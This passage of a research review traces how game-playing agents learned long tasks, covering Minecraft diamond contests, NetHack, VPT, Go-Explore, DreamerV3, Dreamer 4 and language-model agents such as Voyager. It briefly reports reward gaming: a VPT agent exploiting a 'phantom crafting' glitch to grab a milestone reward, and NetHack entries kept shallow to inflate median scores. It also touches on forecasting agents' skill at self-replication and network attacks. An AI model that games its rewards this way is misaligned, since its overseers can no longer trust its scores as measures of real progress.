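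WinOrGoHome also entered the research track, where it came second with 22.97 points. It scored 28 times as much on the same task that year in the open track, which had looser rules. Lin and colleagues' team won the research track with 76.97 points and came second in the open track with 442.38. Its open-track agent was the largely hand-programmed one that found diamonds in 10% of runs and had learned only the tree-chopping.

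In the research track, agents could not find diamonds after 111 hours of practice with disguised controls and no hand-written help, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that they could not yet find diamonds under any conditions. The open track removed all these limits at once, so we cannot tell from it which mattered most. The hand-programmed agent suggests, though, that human knowledge of the game could replace most of the learning.

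The research track was still the better place to compare learning methods. Everyone had the same practice budget and the organisers did the final training, so a team could not win by running its final training on more computers. Under those conditions, Lin and colleagues scored more than three times as much as the runner-up, which is good evidence that their method learned more from the same amount of practice. We can infer little from this result about what either method could achieve with 300 times as much practice.

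### Rare steps and small budgets

Kanervisto and colleagues give two main reasons why diamonds took three years and an easier track. One is that some necessary actions are very rare. To get a wooden pickaxe, a player has to make a crafting table, put it down, face it and give the right command. This only needs to happen once per episode. A programmer can write it as a simple rule, but a learning agent sees few examples, and each one depends on several earlier steps.

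The fifth-placed team from 2019 found that players in the human recordings gave no basic crafting command in 99.93% of recorded moments, and gave the command for a wooden pickaxe in about 0.01%. When the team programmed the crafting by hand and left everything else to three trained agents, the agents' scores rose by 30%, 37% and 92%. Crafting was clearly a bottleneck, but the rarity of the commands doesn't fully explain why. When the agents had the materials for a wooden pickaxe, they gave the command for it a probability of more than 50%, despite having seen it so rarely. They more often failed by making a crafting table and then not placing it.

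The organisers' other explanation is the tight budget of eight million actions, or about 450 full episodes. The evidence for this looks mixed at first, because Lin and colleagues trained for only four million actions and the 2019 runner-up used none.

But those four million actions cover only about 220 full episodes. Even if the agent had played at its final level throughout, it would have held an iron pickaxe in only eight or nine of them. It then had to find a first diamond by luck, and iron is about 20 times as common as diamond in the game. Using the other half of the budget would have added another eight or nine chances. For the diamond, the two explanations are therefore the same. Finding one was rare because the agent seldom got far enough, and at that rate it would have needed far more practice than the rules permitted.

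The game's slow speed was another obstacle. One copy ran at no more than 300 steps a second, so 2.5 billion frames would take a single copy over three months. Only teams with enough computers could run many copies at once, and trying out different training settings multiplied the amount of computing required.

### NetHack, where looser rules were not enough

From the start, the 2021 NetHack Challenge allowed both hand-written programs and machine learning. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 631 submissions. Hand-written programs took the top three places, and the best had nearly three times the median score of the best entry in the neural-network category. Even that neural entry used its network only for fighting and relied on hand-written rules to decide when to explore, eat or manage equipment.

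The winning program, AutoAscend, consisted of strategies that could interrupt each other. It stopped exploring when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting when it needed emergency healing. To avoid starving, it ate safe corpses first, then its stored food, and prayed as a last resort if it had not prayed in the last 500 turns. Its programmers could write these rules directly, whereas a learning agent would have had to discover them from a score that rarely made clear which earlier decision had mattered.

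Nobody came close to winning the game. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, while human games that end in victory average almost seven million. The score gap overstates the skill gap, since some experts win with low scores on purpose, but progress through the dungeon was also poor. Only about one game in 20 with the Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, reached the tenth dungeon level, and winning takes around 50 levels.

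The scoring rules also did some harm. The contest ranked entries first by wins and then, since nobody won, by median score, which pushed teams to improve their results with weak characters. Some kept their agents near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. This protected weak characters but kept them from progressing through the game, and Hambro and colleagues think it probably contributed to the many deaths from hunger. Rewarding progress might have produced agents that got deeper into the dungeon.

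Still, the rules explain much less of the failure than they do in Minecraft. Entrants were free to write whatever they knew about NetHack into their programs, and some wrote thousands of lines. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, later trained networks on games played by AutoAscend. With additional training in the game, their best agent beat earlier fully neural agents by 25% in median score, but larger networks and more training data were not enough to match AutoAscend. In 2021, NetHack could fairly be called unsolved for both hand-written and neural programs. Earlier bots had often made progress by exploiting weaknesses in older versions of the game, and Hambro and colleagues knew of none that had won the version used in the contest.

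## Controlled experiments with human play: demonstrations and video pretraining

It is unclear from the 2021 open track which of its looser rules made diamonds possible. A controlled experiment changes only one ingredient. The most informative ones on human play come from Video PreTraining (VPT), OpenAI's 2022 project, which trained an agent on internet videos. Two smaller systems had already found diamonds in 2020, though very rarely.

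### The first diamonds

*Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) improved on the method that had won the 2019 contest. The program records the order in which items appear in a human player's inventory and turns it into a chain of subtasks, such as six logs, then 24 planks, then a crafting table. A separate network learns each subtask from a mixture of human recordings and its own play, and the share of human recordings shrinks during training. The team tested three agents in the same 1,000 worlds.

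| Agent | Episodes with an iron pickaxe | Episodes with a diamond | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 winner, retrained without a practice limit | 12 | 0 | 57.7 |
| New method, automatic chain of subtasks | 43 | 0 | 74.1 |
| New method, chain adjusted by hand | 83 | 1 | 104.3 |

The retrained winner did no better than its contest score of 61.61, so removing the practice limit apparently didn't help that method by itself. Adjusting the chain by hand nearly doubled the number of iron pickaxes, from 43 to 83. The adjusted version also found one diamond while the automatic version found none, but this is much weaker evidence that the adjustment helped. At one diamond per 83 pickaxes, the automatic version would have averaged only about half a diamond from its 43 pickaxes.

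In *Align-RUDDER*, Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020) took on a harder problem, in which the agent was rewarded only for getting the diamond. They took the ten shortest recordings in which a player got a diamond and wrote each one as a string of letters, one for each kind of inventory change. Then they lined up the strings using biologists' software for comparing proteins. Changes that occurred in the same order across recordings became milestones, which divided the task into 31 subtasks. The agent learned these by behavioural cloning and then reinforcement learning, within the contest's limit of eight million actions.

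The method obtained a diamond in 0.1% of cases, which corresponds to an average success rate of about 80% per subtask. Patil and colleagues point out that at 50% per subtask, the overall rate would have been less than one in two billion. The ten recordings supplied the milestones, but the networks for the subtasks seem to have learned from the larger MineRL collection too, so the method probably needed more human play than the ten recordings.

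Patil and colleagues call their system the first "pure learning method" to mine a diamond, since Skrynnik and colleagues had adjusted their subtasks by hand. They put the success rate of Skrynnik's system at 0.0667%, or one in 1,500, but such numbers are too imprecise to rank the two systems. One diamond in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Both systems also used simplified controls. Which agent was first depends on the controls, who chose the milestones, and whether a single success is enough.

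### From web video to a working player

The internet has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the video doesn't show which keys the player pressed, and behavioural cloning requires that information. Baker and colleagues paid players $20 an hour to record their games along with their key presses. At that rate, 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million. Instead, they used 1,962 hours to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers key presses from the video.

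This labelling model takes in 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, including what happened both before and after each action. If the view rises and drops back, the player presumably jumped. Imitating play is harder, because the model has only past frames and must predict what the player intends to do next. The labelling model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than an imitation model. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings held out of training.

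Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it was unsuitable because it came from another mode of the game or showed the player's face in a corner of the screen. The team paid workers to sort 8,800 still images, then trained a filter on them that cut the video to about 70,000 hours. The labelling model added key presses to this footage, and a new model with half a billion parameters learned to imitate the labelled play.

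Small decisions about the data made a large difference. People press nothing in about 35% of frames, but early versions of the imitator were often idle more than 95% of the time, so the team deleted idle frames from the training data. The finished model could chop trees, swim, hunt and loot village chests. It occasionally made a crafting table but got no further towards a diamond.

Imitating a narrower set of recordings improved the model. The team selected about 3,000 hours of early-game clips from the same web videos by taking the first five minutes of those with labels such as "episode 1" or "new world". After training on these clips, the model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills. The team also tried 420 hours of recordings in which paid players built a house. Training on these raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold, and the model began to make wooden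 and stone tools.

### Reinforcement learning from different starting points

In the last phase, the agent learned by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. It received rewards for 15 kinds of item, with larger rewards for later ones. The team divided the reward for items needed in bulk, so eight logs together earned as much as one crafting table. An agent that collected the full rewarded quantity of every item before diamonds would earn 24 points.

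Baker and colleagues repeated this phase from different starting points. They also tested a penalty that keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of the model it started from.

| Starting point | Penalty | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | no | almost none | never collected logs reliably |
| Model trained on web video | yes | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
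| The same, plus early-game clips | yes | about 25 | diamonds and some diamond pickaxes |
| The same, plus early-game clips | no | at most 4 | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent that started from a random network did about as badly as calculations for random search suggest. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which requires no logs, but this didn't lead to further progress. With the same algorithm and rewards, the agent that started from the web-video model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces. The starting network was nearly the only difference between the two runs, so the result is strong evidence that imitating people can replace the search for the first rewards.

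That agent got stuck at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues suspect that the web-video model was so unlikely to smelt anything, even with ore and a furnace, that reinforcement learning had no smelting to strengthen. The early-game clips got the agent past this point, which is odd because they came from videos the model had already imitated and cover only the first five minutes, when presumably few players are smelting iron. Perhaps they helped indirectly, by getting the agent to the furnace sooner and more often.

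The best starting point was also hard to identify early on. In preliminary runs, an agent that started from the house-building recordings led at first, and the early-game version overtook it only after 800,000 episodes.

The team compared the full system with proficient players who had the same goal.

| Obtained within ten minutes | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, all phases | over 80% | almost 20% | 2.5% |
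| Proficient players | 57% | 15% | 12% |

The agent was better than the players at making iron pickaxes and at least as good at finding diamonds, but much worse at making a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. About four in five players who had a diamond within ten minutes also had the diamond pickaxe by then, compared with about one in eight of the agent's runs that had a diamond. The ten-minute cut-off favoured the agent, which had trained under it, while the players had twenty minutes and less reason to hurry.

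### Keeping a skill until it earns a reward

Without the penalty, the agent stopped progressing after about 100,000 episodes, having obtained only the four items its starting model could already get. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. The pretrained model has imitated people smelting iron, so it may have some latent ability to smelt it. But the agent first spends a long time learning to collect logs and planks, and it may lose the smelting skill before it has any iron ore, because nothing in that period rewards it for remembering how a furnace works.

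The penalty that prevents this is

ρ · KL(π₀, π),

where π₀ is the pretrained model, π is the agent in training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. The weight ρ starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05% after each round of training, so after about 4,000 rounds it is down to roughly 0.03. In the team's tests, a high weight kept the agent from improving and a low one failed to protect its skills, which is why they started high and reduced it gradually.

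The penalty also affects how the agent explores. Training commonly rewards an agent for acting unpredictably when it has no reason to prefer one action over another. With the penalty, such an agent acts like a human player instead. The run without the penalty lost both the protection against forgetting and the human-like exploration, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The comparison otherwise favored that run. At the normal learning rate, the agent did not even learn to collect logs, so the team tried five rates and reported the best.

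Other teams had run into the same problem. Scheller and colleagues included a term to discourage forgetting in their 2019 contest entry. In a simulated moon landing, Skrynnik and colleagues found that an agent gained little from expert recordings if training dropped them too early, but it improved substantially only after training stopped using them. Like the shrinking penalty, this result suggests that an agent should imitate its demonstrators closely at first and depart from them later.

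### How much video, and how many labels

Baker and colleagues also trained models to imitate different amounts of human play, from one hour to the full 70,000. Without further training, only models that had imitated more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After further training on the house-building recordings, only the model that had imitated all 70,000 hours made stone tools.

More data clearly helped, but the exact amounts at which these skills appeared may partly reflect other differences between the models. Models with up to 1,000 hours of data learned from the paid players, with the true key presses, while those with 5,000 hours or more learned from web video. The model with 70,000 hours was also about seven times as large as the others.

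The best model size depended on the training. When the team trained three sizes of model on the same web videos and tested them without further training, the smallest was the best at crafting and made a few wooden tools. After all three had also trained on the house-building recordings, the largest was the best. Baker and colleagues think the larger models may have adapted too closely to the look of web videos, which a little training on the actual game could correct.

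The largest model showed a similar pattern during training. Its performance in direct tests levelled off a third of the way through, but versions from later in training kept getting better results after further training on the house-building recordings. Someone who tested only the pretrained models would have concluded that larger models and longer training were useless. This is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts from quick tests of a new model, because those tests can miss improvements that appear only after further training.

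The project could probably have managed with far fewer labelled recordings. Agents trained by imitation crafted nothing unless the labelling model had trained on at least 10 hours of play, and they made crafting tables only when it had trained on at least 50. Beyond 100 hours there was little or no gain. A hundred hours cost about $2,000, compared with about $40,000 for the 1,962 hours the team used. This test covered only imitation of the early-game clips, so it doesn't show that an agent trained with the cheaper labels would have found diamonds.

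### What it cost

The labels cost much less than the computing. The table lists the number of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training a neural network.

| Phase | Hardware | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Training the labelling model | 32 A100 GPUs | 4 days |
| Imitating web video, largest model | 720 V100 GPUs | about 9 days |
| Imitating early-game clips | 16 A100 GPUs | about 2 days |
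| Imitating house-building | 16 A100 GPUs | about 6 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs | about 6 days |

To save computing, the team applied reinforcement learning to a model half the size of the one pretrained on 720 GPUs, and the smaller model became the agent that found diamonds. It had gone through the videos half as many times, so its pretraining probably took about a quarter as much computing. The team spent about $160,000 on paid players over the whole project, including recordings it never used.

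Pretraining on human play made the diamond pickaxe learnable, but the agent still needed 16.8 billion frames of reinforcement learning, or nearly 27 years of continuous play. This was 2,100 times what the MineRL contests allowed.

### What the experiments leave open

Each result comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. A lucky run could therefore account for some of the early-game clips' advantage. The lack of repeat runs matters little for the comparison with the random network, where the difference was enormous.

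The experiments also don't show that an agent needs web video to find diamonds. Baker and colleagues compare their result with earlier success rates of about 0.1%, but the winner of the 2021 open track had already reached 21% without video pretraining and with about a seventh as much practice. That agent relied instead on human knowledge built into its controls and rewards, and it had 15 minutes per attempt. Video pretraining let Baker and colleagues keep the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

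All the VPT runs used milestone rewards, so we don't know whether the pretrained model could have learned from a reward for the diamond alone. The agent needed help even after the iron pickaxe, since people often take more than 10,000 further actions to find a diamond. Patil and colleagues extracted milestones from recordings instead of using supplied ones, and their agent found diamonds about 200 times less often than VPT.

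Milestone rewards can also encourage behavior that keeps an agent from reaching later milestones. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but an agent that does this leaves behind the crafting table it needs for a stone pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a VPT agent that exploited a "phantom crafting" glitch to collect a milestone reward immediately. This prevented the agent from getting more complex items, so its total reward was lower.

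Later work suggests that an agent can learn most of the task without rewards or recorded key presses. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that follows predicted video of what a player would do next and works out the controls by trying them. After about 140 hours of practice, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of hour-long episodes. However, it never found a diamond, and a hand-written program specified which item its video model should pursue next.

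The VPT agent depended on thousands of hours of Minecraft video, and few activities are as well filmed as Minecraft. Baker and colleagues estimated that they could have collected more than a million hours. The open game-playing model in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) learned from 8,300 hours of recorded play across many games, about an eighth of what VPT had for Minecraft alone. There is presumably no comparable video archive of self-replication or attacks on protected networks. VPT's result therefore helps forecast performance on such tasks only if something else, such as written instructions, can give an agent the same initial skill.

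## Controlled experiments on exploration and world models

VPT got its first rewards by imitating people. Other researchers wanted agents that could find rewards without human recordings, either by searching more systematically or by practising inside a learned model of the game. Much of the work on search used Montezuma's Revenge. The work on learned models produced DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, which also found diamonds.

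### Searching Montezuma's Revenge

The first reward in the game is a key in the starting room. To get it, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a ledge, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. The player loses a life on a bad jump and gets no reward for completing only part of the sequence.

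The deep Q-network, published by DeepMind in 2015, scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. It estimates how much reward each button will lead to, usually presses the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes presses one at random. Before the first key, no button had led to a reward, so the estimates could not help it choose.

Count-based bonuses, introduced for this game in 2016, reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar places. The bonus typically shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The exact same screen seldom appears twice, so a statistical model estimates how familiar each one is and converts the estimate into an approximate count. Random network distillation, from 2018, bases its bonus on prediction errors. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict the list. Its predictions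 are more accurate for screens it has often trained on, so a large error indicates a new one. Neither method needs saved games or knowledge of this game.

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI instead trained an agent using one human demonstration. They loaded a saved game from near the end of the demonstration and let the agent practise from there. Each time it matched the human's score, they moved the starting point a little earlier, until it was playing from the beginning. In the 60-step lock, an agent that started one step earlier each time would need about 120 tries in total, compared with a billion billion for random search. The method needs a demonstration that reaches the reward and a game that can restart from any saved position.

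Go-Explore, first published in 2019, doesn't need a demonstration. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier methods explored badly for two reasons. An agent could use up the novelty bonus near the entrance to a promising area and then have no incentive to return and finish exploring it. It also kept trying random actions on the way to places it already knew, which often stopped it from reaching them.

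Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, along with the best route it has found to each. It picks a place, returns there without exploring on the way, and only then tries random actions. It adds any new place to the archive. To keep the archive manageable, the program shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one place. In the main version, the agent returns by loading a saved game. The routes are fixed lists of button presses, which fail if anything in the game changes, so a last phase trains a network on them as demonstrations, using the backward method from 2018.

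| Player | Average score | Special help |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0 | none |
| DreamerV3 | 1,852 | none |
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm | 2,368 | none |
| Average human | 4,753 | |
| Best earlier result that Ecoffet and colleagues accept | 11,618 | |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | saved games |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | saved games, room number, position, level and keys |

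The game knowledge in the last row consisted of a few facts for telling places apart, but it raised the score about fortyfold, past the human record of 1.2 million. The method also improved mainly in this setting between its two published versions. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports an average score of 43,763 without game knowledge, almost the same as a year later, and 666,474 with it.

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) beat the average human on all 57 games in the standard Atari set without loading saved games. It trains a range of strategies, from pure exploration to pure pursuit of points, and learns which to use at each stage of training. Ecoffet and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because its tests were mostly deterministic. In the stricter version of the test, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so a memorised sequence of button presses doesn't work.

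These scores come from systems with different amounts of practice and computing, so we can't use them to work out how much each idea contributed. An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives better evidence. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only at the end. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves. A count-based method that used the same description of places found no reward, although it trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search. Remembering places and returning to them clearly helped here. But Go-Explore returned by loading saved states, so the result doesn't show how well it would work when the agent has to make its own way back. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained network to return instead.

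### Practising in imagination

DreamerV3 found diamonds despite being poor at the kind of search that Montezuma's Revenge requires. Hafner and colleagues report that it scored less than PPO on that game and 0 on DeepSea, the grid in which the agent must move right every time. Bootstrapped DQN, a directed exploration method, scored a perfect 1 on DeepSea. DreamerV3 has no novelty bonus and explores because training gives it a small reward for acting unpredictably, which matters most when other rewards are rare.

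The strength of the agent in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) is how much it learns from each moment of play. It has three networks that train at the same time. The world model compresses each image into a short code and combines it with a running memory. From these it learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also has to reconstruct the image from the code, which forces the code to keep most of what is visible. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

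To practise, the program picks a moment from the agent's past play and lets the actor continue from there inside the world model, predicting codes without drawing any images. Each imagined sequence lasts 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of Minecraft. Hardly any milestone is that close, so the critic has to account for everything after the sequence ends. The training target for step t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁],

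where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the end of the sequence, R is simply the critic's estimate. The constant λ, set to 0.95, determines how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the critic's immediate estimate. The discount γ, set to 0.997, makes later rewards count for less.

When the agent first makes an iron pickaxe, the critic raises its estimate for the moments just before. When a later imagined sequence ends in one of those moments, the higher estimate becomes part of the target for the sequence's earlier steps, so the estimates for those steps rise too. Over many rounds of training, the value of the pickaxe spreads back to situations much more than 16 steps away.

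DreamerV3's discount limits how far back a reward can influence earlier actions. A reward 17 seconds away counts for 37% of its full value, one a minute away for less than 3%, and one five minutes away for about one part in 67 million. At the start of an episode, the diamond is many minutes away, so it has practically no influence on what DreamerV3 does. The agent chops trees because logs and planks bring rewards soon. It completes a task of many thousands of actions by pursuing a series of nearby rewards that people chose.

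### The diamond result and its comparisons

An early version of DreamerV3, from 2023, found diamonds in 24 of 40 training runs. The first diamond came after 29 million actions, and the best agent found diamonds in only six of several thousand episodes. The team then changed the optimiser, made the memory of past play five times as large and revised parts of the networks. All ten runs of the final version found a diamond within their 100 million actions.

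Scientific American (2025) quotes Hafner's estimate that the agent needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. According to the Nature paper, the whole training also takes nine days on one graphics processor. The 100 million actions amount to about 58 days of play at normal speed, and the team ran 64 copies of the game at once.

The team gave three older algorithms the same number of actions. An agent got one point for each of the twelve milestones, with tiny adjustments for lost and regained health.

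| Algorithm | Average points per episode | Runs that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | all |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | none |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | none |
| PPO | 5.1 | none |

None of these older algorithms learns a world model. Better tuning does not seem to explain DreamerV3's success, because the team adjusted IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft but ran DreamerV3 with its default settings. But DreamerV3 differs from them in many other ways, and the older algorithms might have found diamonds with more training. The winner of the 2021 open track trained on 25 times as many frames and found a diamond in 21% of episodes.

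In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Hafner and colleagues did this on 14 varied tasks. Every technique for stabilising training helped on average, but each was essential only for some tasks. The most important were two adjustments to the world model's training objective, which stop the model from making the codes so easy to predict that they contain no useful information.

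Another ablation tested which training signals shape the codes. DreamerV3 performed much worse without the signal from reconstructing images, while removing the signals from predicting rewards and values did less harm. This helps explain why the method suits sparse rewards, since the agent can learn from every image even if it earns nothing for an hour. The ablation results are averages over 14 tasks, so they don't show which parts the agent needed to find diamonds. In a simplified Minecraft-like game and a 3D maze task, increasing the model's size from 12 million to 400 million parameters also raised scores and reduced the amount of play needed.

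### What "from scratch" included

Hafner and colleagues say that DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds "from scratch", and it did so without human recordings or a training schedule that moved from easy tasks to hard ones. But people helped it in several ways. They chose the twelve milestones and rewarded each one. The agent also received exact counts of over 400 kinds of item, and the highest count of each so far in the episode, so it could tell which milestones it had passed. It chose from only 25 actions, including ready-made commands for crafting. The software held the jump key down long enough to work, and the "jump" action also moved the player forward, since jumping on the spot would not get it onto a block.

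The most important change was to make blocks break within a few steps. Hafner and colleagues assume that breaking a wood block at normal speed takes 400 presses in a row, and calculate that an untrained agent choosing evenly among 25 actions would succeed about once in 10^560 attempts. With the 60 presses that Baker and colleagues count for a log, the chance would still be about one in 10^84.

These changes seem to explain much of the contrast with VPT's run from a random network, which never collected logs reliably. DreamerV3 and the older algorithms also started from random networks, and some of the older algorithms' agents got as far as an iron pickaxe. With the easier controls, an agent could therefore make most of the progress toward the diamond without human recordings or a world model. The world model's clearest advantage was in the last stage, from the pickaxe to the diamond.

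### Dreamer 4: recordings without practice

DreamerV3 improved its world model by playing the game. In 2025, Hafner and colleagues used Dreamer 4 to test whether an agent could learn from recordings alone. They trained it on 2,541 hours of gameplay that the VPT project had recorded from paid players, including the original key presses. The agent had to play using the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

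Training has three phases. A large network first learns to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. The team then trains the same network to imitate the players and to predict when they complete one of 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a crafting table. In the last phase, the agent practises by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It starts from moments in the recordings, so it can practise using an iron pickaxe without first making one. A penalty keeps its behaviour close to that of the version from the second phase, much as in VPT.

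The imagined game is fairly accurate. A person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft world model. But the model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the contents of the imagined inventory sometimes become unclear or change.

The team tested several versions in 1,000 hour-long episodes each. In the real game, software prompted most versions with the next task from a fixed list of 25 entries, from "mine log" to "mine diamond".

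| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from a random network, no prompts | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model, no prompts | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Cloning from a random network | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
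| Dreamer 4, with practice in imagination | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Practice in imagination raised the share of episodes with an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the agent made the pickaxe almost four minutes sooner on average. No other version of the agent found diamonds. The evidence for this difference is decent, despite the small number of diamonds. If the cloning agent had been equally likely to find a diamond after making a pickaxe, it would have found about four diamonds with its 169 pickaxes, and the chance of finding none would have been only about 2%.

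The other two ingredients mattered even more for the pickaxe. Starting from the world model instead of a random network raised the success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. Learning to predict Minecraft video also prepared the agent better than Gemma 3's much larger general training, at least for playing from images with key presses.

The prompts had the largest effect. Without them, the cloning agent that started from the world model made an iron pickaxe in one episode out of 1,000, compared with 169 with them. This is probably because an agent with less than ten seconds of memory can't keep track of where it is in a long task, and the prompts did this for it. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out each stage but did not have to work out their order. Nobody tested the full agent without prompts.

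Even with prompts, Dreamer 4 usually failed to find a diamond, although it made the pickaxe after about 13 minutes on average and so had most of the hour left to mine. Its prompt at this point was just "mine diamond", with no smaller tasks to guide it.

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 beat VPT's imitation-only agent with a hundredth of the data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that the VPT team collected, but the VPT agent trained on only about 70,000 of them, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. The agents also differed in other ways, since VPT learned from estimated key presses and had no prompts. An imitation agent that Hafner's team trained on the recordings of paid players, also without prompts, made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes, while VPT never made one. Part of Dreamer 4's advantage therefore probably comes from the quality and selection of the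 recordings.

Dreamer 4 also needed few recorded key presses to learn how actions affect the game. The team trained world models on all 2,541 hours of video but hid the key presses for most of it. With key presses for 100 hours, the model got at least 85% of the benefit of having them all, on two measures of how closely its predictions matched the real video. When trained with key presses only from the ordinary world, it could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in two other regions, the Nether and the End. VPT's labelling model likewise gained little from more than 100 hours. But the Dreamer 4 tests measured the quality of the predicted video, and the team did not check whether an agent trained with so few key presses would find diamonds.

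### Language models as a source of milestones

If people have to write the milestones, an agent can learn only the long tasks that somebody has broken down. In 2023 and 2024, several groups tried using language models for this work. ELLM gave a language model a description of the agent's situation and rewarded the agent for reaching goals the model suggested. Motif had a language model compare pairs of messages from NetHack and trained a reward function on the model's preferences. In Auto MC-Reward, a language model wrote reward rules for Minecraft as code and revised them after reviewing failed attempts.

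These systems still learned to act by reinforcement learning, with the language model supplying knowledge about what was worth trying. That knowledge makes milestones easier to reach, but only for tasks where the language model can already describe what progress looks like. Minecraft and NetHack are favourable cases because players have written so much about them.

### How one ingredient can replace another

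Human recordings, practice in the real game and a world model are each unnecessary for finding a diamond in Minecraft. DreamerV3 found diamonds without recordings, after about 1,400 hours of practice. Dreamer 4 had 2,541 hours of recordings and found them without ever practising in the real game. VPT found them without a world model.

VPT, which had both recordings and practice, found diamonds far more often than either Dreamer agent, but it used much more of both, including about 140 times as many hours of practice as DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues' count. DreamerV3 trained on one graphics processor but needed easier controls. Dreamer 4 kept the ordinary controls but needed prompts and between 256 and 1,024 specialised AI chips for training. None of the experiments changed just one of these ingredients while keeping the controls, rewards and computing the same, so they don't show, for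 example, how many hours of practice an hour of recordings can replace.

These experiments show that a missing ingredient is weak evidence that a task is out of reach. In 2022, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded from VPT's failed run that an agent needed to learn from human play to make progress in Minecraft. A few months later, DreamerV3 found diamonds without human play, using different controls and a different learning method. The forecaster should have asked what else could produce the early successes that the VPT run lacked.

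Every agent in these experiments used milestones. VPT and DreamerV3 received a reward for each item, and Dreamer 4 had task rewards and a list of what to do next. Even the system by Patil and colleagues, which received a reward only for the diamond, extracted milestones from human recordings.

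## Complete games played by language-model agents

A language model has probably learned Minecraft's milestones from written guides. In 2023, two groups tested whether that knowledge could fully replace training on gameplay.

### Diamonds without training on play

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write programs for Mineflayer, the library that the four agents of 2026 also used. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the player's possessions and past successes, such as smelting iron. It then wrote a program for the task and revised it for up to four rounds, using the game's feedback and any error messages. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the harness saved the program in a skill library for later programs to use.

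Voyager explored freely in three runs, choosing its own tasks, with a limit of 160 rounds of prompting. It made iron tools in all three runs, after 21 rounds on average, but made a diamond tool in only one. It did better with a fixed goal. When asked to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world, with an empty inventory but its old skill library, it succeeded in all three attempts. The player kept its possessions after dying, which made the game easier.

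The choice of tasks mattered most. When the team replaced GPT-4's proposals with tasks in random order, the agent obtained 93% fewer kinds of item. Removing the check on whether a task was complete reduced the number by 73%. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, the agent obtained less than a fifth as many kinds. None of the three exploration runs without the skill library made a diamond tool, but only one of three made one with the library, which is hardly evidence of a difference.

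*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and gave it more help. One part of the system broke a goal into subgoals, using recipes and text from the Minecraft wiki. Another planned a series of actions for each subgoal, such as "mine", "craft" and "dig down", and hand-written scripts carried them out. The agent found a diamond in 67.5% of attempts, compared with VPT's 20%. Over many attempts, it also obtained all 262 items that the team counted in the Overworld, where players start. When the team skipped the subgoals and asked for the whole plan at once, the agent could still do short tasks but seldom got far towards a diamond.

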